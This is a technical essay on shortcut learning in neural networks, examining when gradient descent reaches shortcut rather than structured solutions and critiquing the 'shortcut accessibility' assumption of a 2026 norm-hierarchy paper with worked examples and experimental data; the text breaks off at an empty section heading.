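# When gradient descent can reach a shortcut solution, and why no general condition is known

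## Interpolants, shortcuts and what it means for training to reach a solution

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network gets answers right by using a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes several cases. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. A pneumonia detector was identifying the hospital each X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan. Networks like these could often have fitted the same data in another way, but training produced the shortcut, and deep learning theory cannot yet predict in general when this will happen. The difficulty is partly mathematical and partly that "training finds the shortcut" can mean several things, some of which are true in cases where others are false.

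To study when networks stop relying on shortcuts, Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, built an artificial data set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They gave each class its own colour and painted a four-pixel border around every picture. In 95% of the training pictures the border has the colour of the correct class, and in the other 5% it has one of the nine wrong colours, picked at random. The roughly 47,500 pictures whose border agrees with the label are the majority examples, the other 2,500 or so are the minority examples, and the minority share q is 0.05.

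### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The network is a function f(θ, x) that takes a picture x and returns ten scores, one per class; the highest score is its prediction. θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, often millions of them. A loss L(θ) measures how badly the scores fit the training labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small move against its slope:

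θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of pictures at each step. Theorists often let η shrink to zero, so that the steps become a smooth path called gradient flow, given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient flow is easier to analyse, but it leaves out the effects of step size, and some of those effects determine which solutions training can reach.

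Training usually starts from an initialisation in which all the weights are drawn at random from a distribution centred on zero. If the scale of the draw is small, the weights have to grow many times larger before the network can fit anything, and which weights grow depends on the data. By contrast, Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a network whose output is multiplied by a large constant can fit its data while its weights barely change.

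The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay reduces it by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate, in addition to the usual gradient update. The margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no prediction, so theorists usually divide the margin by some measure of weight size before comparing networks.

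The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes the speed of learning. It is a matrix K with a row and a column for each training example. For a network with a single output, the entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of f(θ, xᵢ) and f(θ, xⱼ) with respect to the weights. The entry is large when a step that changes the output on one picture also changes it in the same direction on the other. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the vector r of training errors obeys dr/dt = −Kr. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set, and it shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For instance, if all red-bordered pictures have similar gradients, a pattern such as "red border, therefore frog" will have a large eigenvalue and the network will fit it early. The kernel changes as the weights move, so eigenvalues computed at the start are reliable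 only when the weights stay close to their initial values.

### Why one training set has many interpolants

An interpolant is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. With squared error, this means zero loss. Common classification losses never reach zero at finite weights, so the working definition for them is that the model classifies every example correctly with a margin above some fixed positive number.

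A network with more weights than examples generally has many interpolants, and counting equations gives a rough idea of how many. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each equation typically removes one dimension. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for a smooth network with n weights and d examples, where n > d, the zero-loss weights, if there are any, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. A network with ten outputs has ten equations per example, or 500,000 for the bordered photographs. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11.2 million weights in the versions that Truong and Truong trained, which leaves more than ten million dimensions free. This is an estimate, not a proof, because ResNet-18's units have a kink and Cooper's theorem requires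 smoothness. Truong and Truong's smaller network has 287,850 weights, fewer than the number of equations. It might still classify every training picture correctly, because a margin condition is an inequality and removes no dimensions.

Much of this freedom is redundant. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. A large surface of interpolants therefore does not prove that one of them relies on the border and another on the object in the picture. We can prove this for wide enough networks using another of Cooper's results. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and no two inputs are identical, then for any labels there is a setting of the weights that fits them. If we add any finite set of pictures with wrong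 borders to the training set and label them by their borders, a wide enough network can fit the enlarged set. Such a network fits every original example and follows the border on every added picture. If we label the added pictures by content instead, the same argument gives an interpolant that follows content on them.

Both kinds of interpolant have the same training loss, so if training favours one kind, the cause must be something else, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser. A training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others is called its implicit bias. The best-understood case is a linear model with more weights than examples, where gradient descent started from zero converges to the interpolant with the smallest norm.

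### What makes a feature a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class. Position, shape and even the number of white pixels all gave the right answer on the training pictures, so there was nothing in them to identify shape as the intended rule.

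So the definition needs a second distribution, Q, chosen in advance, alongside the distribution of the training data, P. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels under P but not under Q, and a core feature predicts them under both. For the bordered photographs, Q could be the same photographs with border colours drawn independently of class. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut solution similarly in terms of loss: its loss is low on P, but its loss on Q is far above that of the best solution for both distributions together. The same feature can be a shortcut for one choice of Q and not for another. For example, if every picture the network will ever be given has the correct border for its class, the border is a good feature to use.

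The 5% of minority examples rule out a network that reads only the border, since it gets about 2,500 training pictures wrong and so is not an interpolant. But a network that reads the border and memorises those exceptions is an interpolant, and the training loss cannot distinguish it from a structured solution, meaning an interpolant that relies on core features. Testing on fresh pictures from P may even favour the border. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019), a ResNet-18 trained by plain SGD on ordinary CIFAR-10 scored 84.8% on test pictures, whereas reading only the border would score 95% on fresh pictures from P. Zhao makes the related point that if a feature agrees with the label at the same rate in every training environment, the data contain no sign that the rate could ever differ.

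Some definitions also require a shortcut to be simpler than the target. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the target on the training domain and is shorter than the target. Using this definition to study what gradient descent reaches would assume part of the answer, because whether the shortcut is simpler, and whether simplicity makes training find it sooner, both need to be shown.

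Poor accuracy under Q is also weak evidence of shortcut use, because a network can fail for other reasons. A better test uses inputs in which the two features indicate different answers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, pairs each instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training, and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. With photographs, one could put a truck's border on a frog and count how often the network answers "truck". In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) compare networks by which changes to the input leave their output the same. By that standard, a network does not rely on the border if changing it never changes the network's answer.

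### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a network "has a shortcut solution" may mean any of these:

1. A shortcut solution exists among the interpolants.
2. It has the lowest parameter norm of all interpolants.
3. It is reachable from some start.
4. It is accessible: training from the usual random start arrives there with high probability within the training budget.
5. Training stays there once it has arrived.

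A shortcut solution can exist without having the lowest norm of all the interpolants. For example, a linear model might put weight w₁ on a border cue of size 1 and w₂ on a core cue of size 2, where both cues agree with the label for every training input. The interpolants are the solutions of w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, a toy problem that Zhao works through. The border-only solution (1, 0) has norm 1. The lowest-norm solution is (1/5, 2/5), which has norm about 0.45 and gets four fifths of its output from the core cue.

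A shortcut can have the lowest norm and still be unreachable, depending on what "reachable" means. Every interpolant is reachable from itself, because the gradient there is zero. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the set of starting points that lead to the solution, or to interpolants arbitrarily close to it, must have positive volume. Under gradient descent with step size η, a minimum generally fails this test if the curvature of the loss there exceeds 2/η, since each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (2018) gives a function of one variable with minima at 1 and 2, where the curvature is 4 and 10. At a step size of 0.3 the limit is about 6.7, so gradient descent can settle at 1 but not at 2. If the function is reflected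 so that the sharper minimum lies at 1 and the flatter one at 2, and the sharper one is the shortcut, then the shortcut has the lower norm, but training converges to it only from a set of starting points with zero volume. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves, for the networks it treats, that above some step size the set of starting points that lead to any minimum at all has zero volume.

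Liu and colleagues found solutions that are reachable from some starting weights but not accessible from the usual random start. They first trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the pictures, then used the resulting weights as the start for training on the correct labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy from both starts, but test accuracy was 56.0% from the pretrained weights and 84.8% from the random start. These poor interpolants are not shortcut solutions, because the data held no planted cue, but a shortcut can likewise be reachable from some start and not from the usual one. The poor solution was slightly closer to the random start than the good one was (0.88 against 0.95, relative to the size of the final weights), so distance does not explain why training from the random start missed it.

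Training can find a solution and then leave it. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a two-stage experiment in which full-batch gradient descent first went from a random start to an interpolant that generalised poorly. SGD with randomly perturbed labels, started at that interpolant, then moved to a flatter one that did much better on test images. Ordinary minibatch SGD would have stayed at the first interpolant, because the gradient of every batch vanishes at an interpolant with zero loss. The optimiser changed between the stages, but weight decay can have a comparable effect within a single run, because it still shrinks the weights where the loss gradient is zero.

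Not every one of the five claims includes the one before it. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with a small step size from a random start ends at the point on the line nearest that start, which is almost never the point of least norm. A solution can therefore be accessible without having the least norm.

### The question in full

Truong and Truong assume that training reaches the shortcut solutions first, and they leave the conditions for this as an open problem. Their definition requires training to reach a solution at some finite time, without specifying a budget or a probability of failure. A version that one could prove or refute must specify both and define what counts as reaching a solution.

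Take a small tolerance ε, and consider test pictures from Q on which the border and the label disagree. The shortcut set contains the weights with training error at most ε that follow the border on, say, at least 90% of those pictures. The structured set contains the weights with training error at most ε that follow the label on at least 90% of them. No setting of the weights belongs to both. The question is then:

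> Given the data, architecture, optimiser and distribution of initial parameters, when does training enter the shortcut set within T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, and when does it do so before reaching a structured solution?

Let τ_S and τ_C be the first steps at which the weights lie in the shortcut set and in the structured set. The first half of the question is when Pr(τ_S ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ, and the second half is when Pr(τ_S ≤ T and τ_S < τ_C) ≥ 1 − δ. The probability is over the random initialization and the random batches.

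Each item on the list can change the answer. Architecture can remove a shortcut altogether. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have sorted stars from moons by position. The tolerance ε matters as much. If ε is just above q, a network that uses only the borders already counts as having reached a solution. If ε is below q, the network must also fit some of the minority examples, which may take far longer, and it may learn core features in the process.

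LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a theorem of this form in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They study a two-layer network that takes d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether two particular inputs differ, and a third input agrees with the label except in a fraction q of examples. They give a step T at which, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples, where the third input agrees with the label, and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, where it doesn't. The result describes the network only at step T, and it requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so the training error of a network that uses only the third input shrinks too.

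## Shortcut accessibility as an assumption, and the case made for it

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training reaches a shortcut in one small model. Truong and Truong wanted a theory that covers many networks. They study how long a network that relies on a shortcut takes to abandon it under weight decay. They measure this time from the point when training reaches the shortcut, so they need to assume that it does. They call this assumption shortcut accessibility, label it (A5) and give three reasons to believe it.

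### The norm-hierarchy framework

The training rule is gradient descent with weight decay and noise:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + 2λθₜ) + ηξₜ

Here ξₜ is the random error in the gradient, with mean zero and mean squared size at most σ². Under Definition 2.1, the interpolants include a shortcut region M_sc, whose members rely on spurious features, and a structured region M_st, whose members capture the mechanism that generated the data.

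Definition 2.2 orders these regions by the size of their weights. It requires two constants, V_sc > V_st > 0, such that every member of M_sc has a squared norm of at least V_sc and some member of M_st has a squared norm of at most V_st. Truong and Truong justify this order by saying that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few directions and needs large weights there, while a structured solution spreads that power over many features with small weights. Definition 2.4 defines shortcut accessibility as the condition that, at some finite time T_sc, the training loss is at most a tolerance ε₀ and the squared norm is at least V_sc.

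The theorems draw on five assumptions:

- (A1) The loss is smooth: its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move.
- (A2) The loss gradient is zero at every interpolant.
- (A3) The step size η is at most λ/β.
- (A4) Definitions 2.1 and 2.2 hold.
- (A5) Definition 2.4 holds.

From these Truong and Truong derive their delay law for the time between reaching the shortcut and reaching a structured solution:

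T = Θ((1/γ) log(V_sc/V_st))

The symbol Θ means that the delay lies between two constant multiples of the expression. The rate γ is ηλ for SGD and at least ηλ for AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient step by the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. Doubling λ with the norms fixed should therefore halve the delay, and raising the norm ratio from 10 to 100 should double it.

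The bound on how fast the norm shrinks uses only (A1) to (A3), and the matching lower bound adds (A4). (A5) is not used until the final theorem, which needs it to ensure that the network reaches the shortcut. That theorem covers three regimes. Under weak decay the network stays at the shortcut, under intermediate decay it leaves after a delay, and under strong decay it never fits the data. The theorem assumes (A5) in all three regimes, but (A5) is false under strong decay.

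### What Definition 2.4 leaves out

Truong and Truong describe (A5) in words as the claim that training reaches the shortcut region before the structured one. Definition 2.4 is much weaker. It requires only that the weights at time T_sc have a low loss and a large norm, not that they lie in M_sc. It also does not mention the structured region, so it does not establish which region training reaches first.

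A large norm is poor evidence of a shortcut, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can increase the norm without changing the function. For a network with one hidden layer, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, multiply the first layer's weights θ₁ by any α > 0 and divide the second layer's weights θ₂ by α. The squared norm becomes α²‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖²/α², which grows without limit as α grows. Any structured interpolant can therefore be rescaled until its squared norm exceeds V_sc, while still computing the same function. A run that ended at the rescaled network would satisfy Definition 2.4 with no shortcut involved. Definition 2.2 does not rule this out, because it puts an upper limit on the norm of only one structured solution.

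The tolerance ε₀ also matters. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which averages minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. On the bordered photographs with q = 0.05, a network that reads only the border minimizes this loss by giving 95% probability to the border's class and splitting the other 5% evenly among the remaining nine. Its loss is then about 0.31, so a border-only network can meet the tolerance only if ε₀ is at least that large. If the tolerance is on the training error instead, the threshold is q.

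The same two researchers, Truong Xuan Khanh and Truong Quynh Hoa, make a matching assumption in a companion study with colleagues, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a prime, usually 97, on half of all possible sums. Such networks often show grokking, meaning that they fit every training sum early but get new sums right only much later. Memorisation serves as the shortcut here, and they assume that the optimiser reaches a memorising solution with a large norm. They acknowledge that their theory does not address whether memorisation occurs in the first place.

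Experiments by Khanh and colleagues show that training may not reach a solution that memorises the training data. With a step size of 0.001 and λ = 1, AdamW memorised and later generalised in all five runs. With the same settings, data and architecture, SGD shrank the weights almost to zero in all five runs and never fitted the training sums. Khanh and colleagues give a sufficient condition for memorisation, which is that the loss gradient dominates weight decay up to some time t₀ and the loss falls below ε₀ by then. The second part assumes most of what one would want to prove, which is that training reaches a low loss.

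Their sweep over weight decay also shows that Definition 2.4 can misclassify networks that have generalised. The squared norm at memorisation averaged 14,808 at λ = 0.001 and 599 at λ = 2. V_sc is a lower bound on the squared norm of every memorising solution, so it is at most about 599. But at λ = 0.1, networks that had already generalised had an average squared norm of 1,942. Their loss was low and their norm was above V_sc, so they met the definition of being at the shortcut.

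### Norm proximity

The norm proximity argument is that training starts with very small weights and so reaches the solution with the smaller norm first. Truong and Truong put the initial squared norm at O(1/d), at most a constant divided by the number of weights d, which would be far below both V_sc and V_st. They then say that the shortcut has the lower norm "by the norm hierarchy assumption" and conclude that training reaches it sooner.

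Definition 2.2, the norm hierarchy assumption, gives the shortcut the higher norm. The reversed order appears again in the discussion of large language models, so it is unlikely to be accidental. Neither order supports both the argument for shortcut accessibility and the delay law. Under the definition's order, a network whose norm grows from near zero passes V_st before V_sc, so the argument favours the structured solution. Reversing the order makes log(V_sc/V_st) negative, and the predicted delay is then negative too.

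The estimate of the initial norm is also wrong. Truong and Truong used Kaiming (He) initialisation, from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which draws each weight with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. A layer with m outputs has nm weights, so its expected squared norm is nm × 2/n = 2m. The six convolutional layers and final classifier in their network have 32, 32, 64, 64, 128, 128 and 10 outputs, or 458 in total, so the expected squared norm is 916. By comparison, 1/d is about 0.0000035 for the network's 287,850 weights. The mistake may come from considering the variance of a single weight, which shrinks as layers widen even though the expected squared norm of all the weights grows.

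If "Kaiming initialisation" means the published formula, this network's squared norm began at about 40% of the 2,222 it peaked at during training. But the name is ambiguous in PyTorch, the software library used for these experiments. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.conv* shows that a convolutional layer calls the Kaiming function by default, but with a setting that makes the weights smaller. According to PyTorch's *Conv2d* documentation, the weights are drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Each weight then has variance 1/(3n), each layer has an expected squared norm of m/3, and the whole network starts with a squared norm of about 153.

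The reported norms fit the published formula better. Truong and Truong write that the total norm grew by 73% at λ = 0.1. Growth of 73% from 153 would give about 265, far below the peak of 2,222. Yet they report that with this much decay, the norm fell by at most 21.6% from its peak. A starting norm between about 1,000 and 1,300 would match both percentages. But even 153 is tens of millions of times larger than 1/d.

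The argument would still fail with a corrected estimate, because the norm is a single number, and a network with millions of weights can have the right norm but be at the wrong point in weight space. Distance from initialization is a better guide to position, but the poor interpolants found by Liu and colleagues show that it can also be misleading.

### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent tends to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. Truong and Truong argue that it therefore learns shortcuts first, because they are "by definition simpler". But a shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the label when conditions change, and such a feature need not be simple. Suppose growers packed ripe tomatoes in round boxes and unripe ones in square boxes. A ripeness classifier could use colour, which is the core feature, or box shape, which is the shortcut, and colour might well be easier to learn.

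Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured how simple different cues are and which ones networks prefer. They used pictures of plain shapes on a black background in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the class perfectly. After training, they broke the link between the cues and checked which one the network followed. Three different architectures, each trained from ten random starts, all preferred colour. Accuracy was near 100% on colour, and for two of the architectures it was at chance on the other cues. The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network in one family that could learn it on its own with under 1% training error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even a network with 273,000 could not learn orientation to that standard. The third architecture also picked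 up the other cues, and its preferences followed the same order.

This is good evidence that training favours whichever cue is simpler. It supports (A5) only where the shortcut is the simpler cue, and in these experiments no training picture contradicted any cue. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were always right, but used the high-level cue as well when some training examples contradicted the low-level one.

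Using a shortcut early is also different from reaching a shortcut interpolant, since a network that uses only the border still gets the minority pictures wrong. Simplicity bias explains how the network comes to rely on the border, but not whether it then memorises the exceptions or learns what frogs and trucks look like. (A5) depends on which of these happens.

The evidence on gradient descent that Truong and Truong cite includes a result by Valle-Perez and colleagues about randomly drawn weights, not trained ones. As Scimeca and colleagues explain it, the probability that random weights compute a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) measures the complexity of f and a and b are constants. Simple functions may therefore fill most of the weight space. Getting from this to (A5) requires a further argument that training samples the space in roughly the same proportions. Other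 theorems do address the order in which gradient descent learns features, but for restricted models.

### Flat basins

The remaining argument is that shortcut solutions sit in wide, flat basins of the loss, which training reaches from many starting points, while structured solutions lie beyond narrow passages. Truong and Truong cite Dinh and colleagues for the flat basins, but Dinh and colleagues criticise the usual measures of flatness. The rescaling by α changes the curvature of the loss as well as the norm, so for any minimum with non-zero curvature there is an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, every such minimum is infinitely flat. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat solutions can generalise perfectly on synthetic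 tasks.

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) gives better evidence. It reports that on handwritten digits the loss was surprisingly flat around solutions from training data with a shortcut, and valley-shaped around solutions from data without one. Scimeca and colleagues measured basins by retraining, which avoids the problem with curvature. For each cue, they trained a network to rely on it, using pictures where only that cue predicted the label. They then moved the network's weights a set distance in a random direction and trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on pictures where every cue worked. Networks moved away from a colour solution returned to relying on colour, even when the distance was large. Networks moved away from a shape, scale or orientation solution relied more on colour the further they were moved.

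That experiment started from finished solutions, whereas (A5) is about the usual random start. A wide basin makes it more likely that a random start lies inside it, but this would need to be checked. A wide basin also counts against the rest of the theory, because the delay law is about networks leaving the basin, and a basin that pulls in networks from a distance should be hard to leave.

### The escape proof

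Suppose (A5) holds and the network is at a shortcut interpolant. The loss gradient there is zero, so without noise the update is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2ηλ)θₜ. Each step multiplies the squared norm by (1 − 2ηλ)², which is at most 1 − ηλ when ηλ ≤ 1/2. Truong and Truong apply this inequality repeatedly until the squared norm has fallen from V_sc to V_st, and take the number of steps as the escape time.

The proof of the inequality covers only weights in M_sc, all of which have a squared norm of at least V_sc by Definition 2.2. The entire fall from V_sc to V_st therefore happens outside M_sc, where the loss gradient is generally not zero. Reaching V_st would not make the solution structured, because shrinking every weight by the same factor moves the weights in a straight line towards the origin, and a structured solution need not lie near that line.

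For the CNN in the border experiments, we can work out what does lie on it. The parameter count of 287,850 leaves room for only ten biases (constants added to a unit's input), all in the final classifier. If we ignore those biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c⁷, because the network has seven layers of weights. When the squared norm has halved, c is 0.71 and the scores are at 9% of their original size. The class with the highest score is still the same for every picture, so the network still follows the border, but with less confidence.

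What can move it elsewhere is the loss gradient, which comes back as the scores shrink. The two-weight model with interpolants w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 shows how this works. Start from the border-only solution (1, 0) and train on half the squared error with a small λ. Weight decay pulls the weights towards the origin, the loss gradient pushes them back to the line, and together they slide the weights along it towards the least-norm solution (1/5, 2/5). After t steps the squared norm is approximately

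0.2 + 0.8(1 − 2ηλ)²ᵗ

The slide takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ) for small step sizes, as in the delay law. But the time to come within ε of 0.2 depends on log(0.8/ε), not on the ratio of the two squared norms, which is 5. The slide also depends on the gradient that the proof sets to zero. It ends at a solution that relies mostly on the core cue because the model is linear and that solution has the least norm, and neither condition is guaranteed in a deep network.

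The lower bound has a similar weakness. Truong and Truong assume that one step multiplies the squared norm by at least 1 − cηλ, for some constant c, and deduce that no first-order method can make the transition faster. Away from the interpolants, the loss gradient can shrink the norm too, so the assumption needs its own proof.

### The experiments

In the main experiments, Truong and Truong trained the CNN on the bordered photographs for 200 epochs with AdamW. They measured clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on test pictures without borders. With q = 0.05, they tried seven strengths of weight decay:

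| Weight decay λ | Squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grows to 5,000–14,000, then falls by less than 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norms roughly match the theory's predictions, but the accuracies do not. The theory predicts that networks keep the shortcut under weak decay and give it up under intermediate decay, yet clean accuracy was highest under weak decay. In a figure caption, Truong and Truong place the peak in the intermediate range, contradicting the numbers in their text. Their ResNet-18 runs fit the theory better. Without normalisation layers, clean accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics of the current batch, the corresponding accuracies were 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%.

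At λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell by 66% in a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation and by 67% in one with group normalisation, which uses statistics from groups of channels within one picture. Clean accuracy was 78.1% with batch normalisation but 50.5% with group normalisation. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is necessary for the transition but not sufficient. The CNN runs under weak decay cast doubt on whether it is necessary, since their norms hardly fell and they had the best clean accuracy of the sweep.

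The delay did not scale with 1/λ on these photographs. The correlation was −0.43, but under the law it should be strongly positive. Truong and Truong attribute the failure to a lack of "clean norm separation". This condition requires some quantity that equals 1 on shortcut solutions and 0 on structured ones, rises or falls steadily with the squared norm, and switches quickly compared with the escape time. However, their summary table marks this condition as confirmed for these photographs. The condition is also hard to check before training because it depends on how quickly the transition happens.

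They then fixed λ at 0.1 and varied how often the border matched the label. Clean accuracy was 78.2% when it matched half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%. The last figure is chance level for ten classes, and it is the paper's best evidence that training can end at a shortcut. It is hard to reconcile with the delay law, because a structured solution can also fit images whose borders always match the label. If that solution has the lower norm, weight decay should bring the network to it after a finite delay. Perhaps 200 epochs were too few, or perhaps the border solution has the lower norm when there are no exceptions to memorise.

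None of this tests which solution a network reaches first. Truong and Truong evaluated the networks every five epochs but don't report when any network entered the shortcut region or the structured one. Their tests also never put the two cues in conflict, since one set of pictures has no borders and another has borders around plain grey. A network that classifies a grey square by its border could still ignore the border whenever the picture contains a frog.

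They also trained on two standard data sets. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every strength of weight decay. Guessing would give 50%, so these networks probably followed the background regardless of weight decay. On CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the task was to detect a smile and the suspected shortcut was blond hair. Accuracy on the worst group was 89.1%, 88.0% and 87.0% as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 to 1, while average accuracy was between 90.2% and 90.9%. The gap of a few points suggests that the networks made little use of the shortcut.

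In the CelebA runs, the final squared norm was 20,198 at the weakest decay and 546 at the strongest, a ratio of 37. Truong and Truong cite this ratio as confirmation that V_sc is much greater than V_st, though they attribute it to the bordered photographs. But the ratio compares networks trained with different λ, and stronger decay gives smaller weights whatever the network has learned. The networks differed by only about two points in worst-group accuracy, so the ratio cannot be one between shortcut and structured solutions.

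A sounder comparison is between two points in the same run. Khanh and colleagues did this for addition modulo 97 at λ = 1, where the squared norm typically fell from about 3,900 when the network had memorised the training sums to about 300 after it generalised. However, a follow-up, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), identifies a change in the network's internal representations as a more immediate signal of generalisation than the change in norm.

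### A named gap and its candidate causes

A theory of how networks leave shortcuts needs a separate theory of how they get there, and (A5) marks the place where that theory is missing. The arguments for it are still useful as a list of possible causes, provided that each refers to something one can measure:

- **Initial scale.** How large are the starting weights compared with the weights at which the network first fits the data? One can multiply the start by a constant and leave everything else alone.
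- **Optimiser and weight decay.** The grokking runs show that a change of optimiser can decide whether training reaches a memorising solution at all.
- **Relative complexity of the cues.** The smallest network that learns each cue separately gives an estimate that does not depend on which cue we call the shortcut.
- **Minority share.** The comparison that matters is between q and the training error at which we say that the network has arrived.
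- **Basin width.** This has to include the usual random start, not just the neighbourhood of a finished solution.

The border experiments already varied λ, q and the architecture. They could also test (A5) if each evaluation included pictures whose border and content disagree, and recorded how often the network follows the border and how often it follows the content. Together with the training error, these rates would show, to within five epochs, which region the network entered first. They would not show which region has the smaller norm, which we need to know to tell whether weight decay pushes a network away from the shortcut or holds it there.

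## Whether the shortcut is the lower-norm solution

Truong and Truong say in one place that the shortcut has a higher norm than the structured solution, and in another that it has a lower one. Either can be true, depending on how much weight each feature needs and how many training examples a network must memorise if it relies on the shortcut.

### A worked example

In one simple case, a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the labels are +1 and −1. The margin is the label times the score, and every training example must have a margin of at least 1. The core feature is 0.5 times the label. The shortcut is 2 times the label on majority examples and −2 times the label on minority examples. Each example also has a private noise coordinate, which has size 10 for that example and is 0 for all others. A weight on a private coordinate changes only that example's score,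 so the classifier can use it to memorise the example.

Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 2, for a squared norm of 1/0.5² = 4, however many examples there are. Using the shortcut takes a weight of 0.5, which costs 1/2² = 0.25 and gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. Lifting a minority example from −1 to 1 takes a weight of 2/10 on its private coordinate, which adds 0.04. With m minority examples the total is

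0.25 + 0.04m

This is 3.97 for 93 minority examples and 4.01 for 94, so the shortcut is cheaper up to 93 and dearer from 94. For a core feature of size c, a shortcut of size s and noise of size z, the shortcut is cheaper when

m < (z²/4)(1/c² − 1/s²)

If the core feature is at least as large as the shortcut, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the shortcut never has the lower norm. Doubling the core feature's size from 0.5 to 1 lowers the tipping point from 93 minority examples to 18. The comparison depends on the number of minority examples, not their share. At q = 0.05, a training set of 1,000 has 50 of them and the shortcut has the lower norm, but a training set of 10,000 has 500, which raises the shortcut's squared norm to 20.25 and makes it the higher of the two.

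The true minimum-norm solution uses both features. Suppose there are so many majority examples that memorising them would not reduce the norm. If the shortcut supplies a part u of their margin and the core feature supplies 1 − u, each minority example needs a further 2u from its private coordinate. The squared norm is then 4(1 − u)² + (0.25 + 0.04m)u², which is smallest at u = 4/(4.25 + 0.04m).

| Minority examples m | Shortcut plus memorising | True minimum | Shortcut's part u | Margin on a new minority example |
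|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.94 | −0.88 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| 93 | 3.97 | 1.99 | 0.502 | −0.004 |
| 94 | 4.01 | 2.00 | 0.499 | +0.001 |
| 500 | 20.25 | 3.34 | 0.16 | +0.67 |

Comparing the two pure solutions gives the right answer about new minority examples, whose private coordinates have no weight yet. The least-norm classifier gets these examples wrong up to m = 93 and right from m = 94. With a smaller majority, the switch happens at a smaller m (about 84 for 900 majority examples), because the classifier also memorises the majority a little.

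### Noisy core features and larger models

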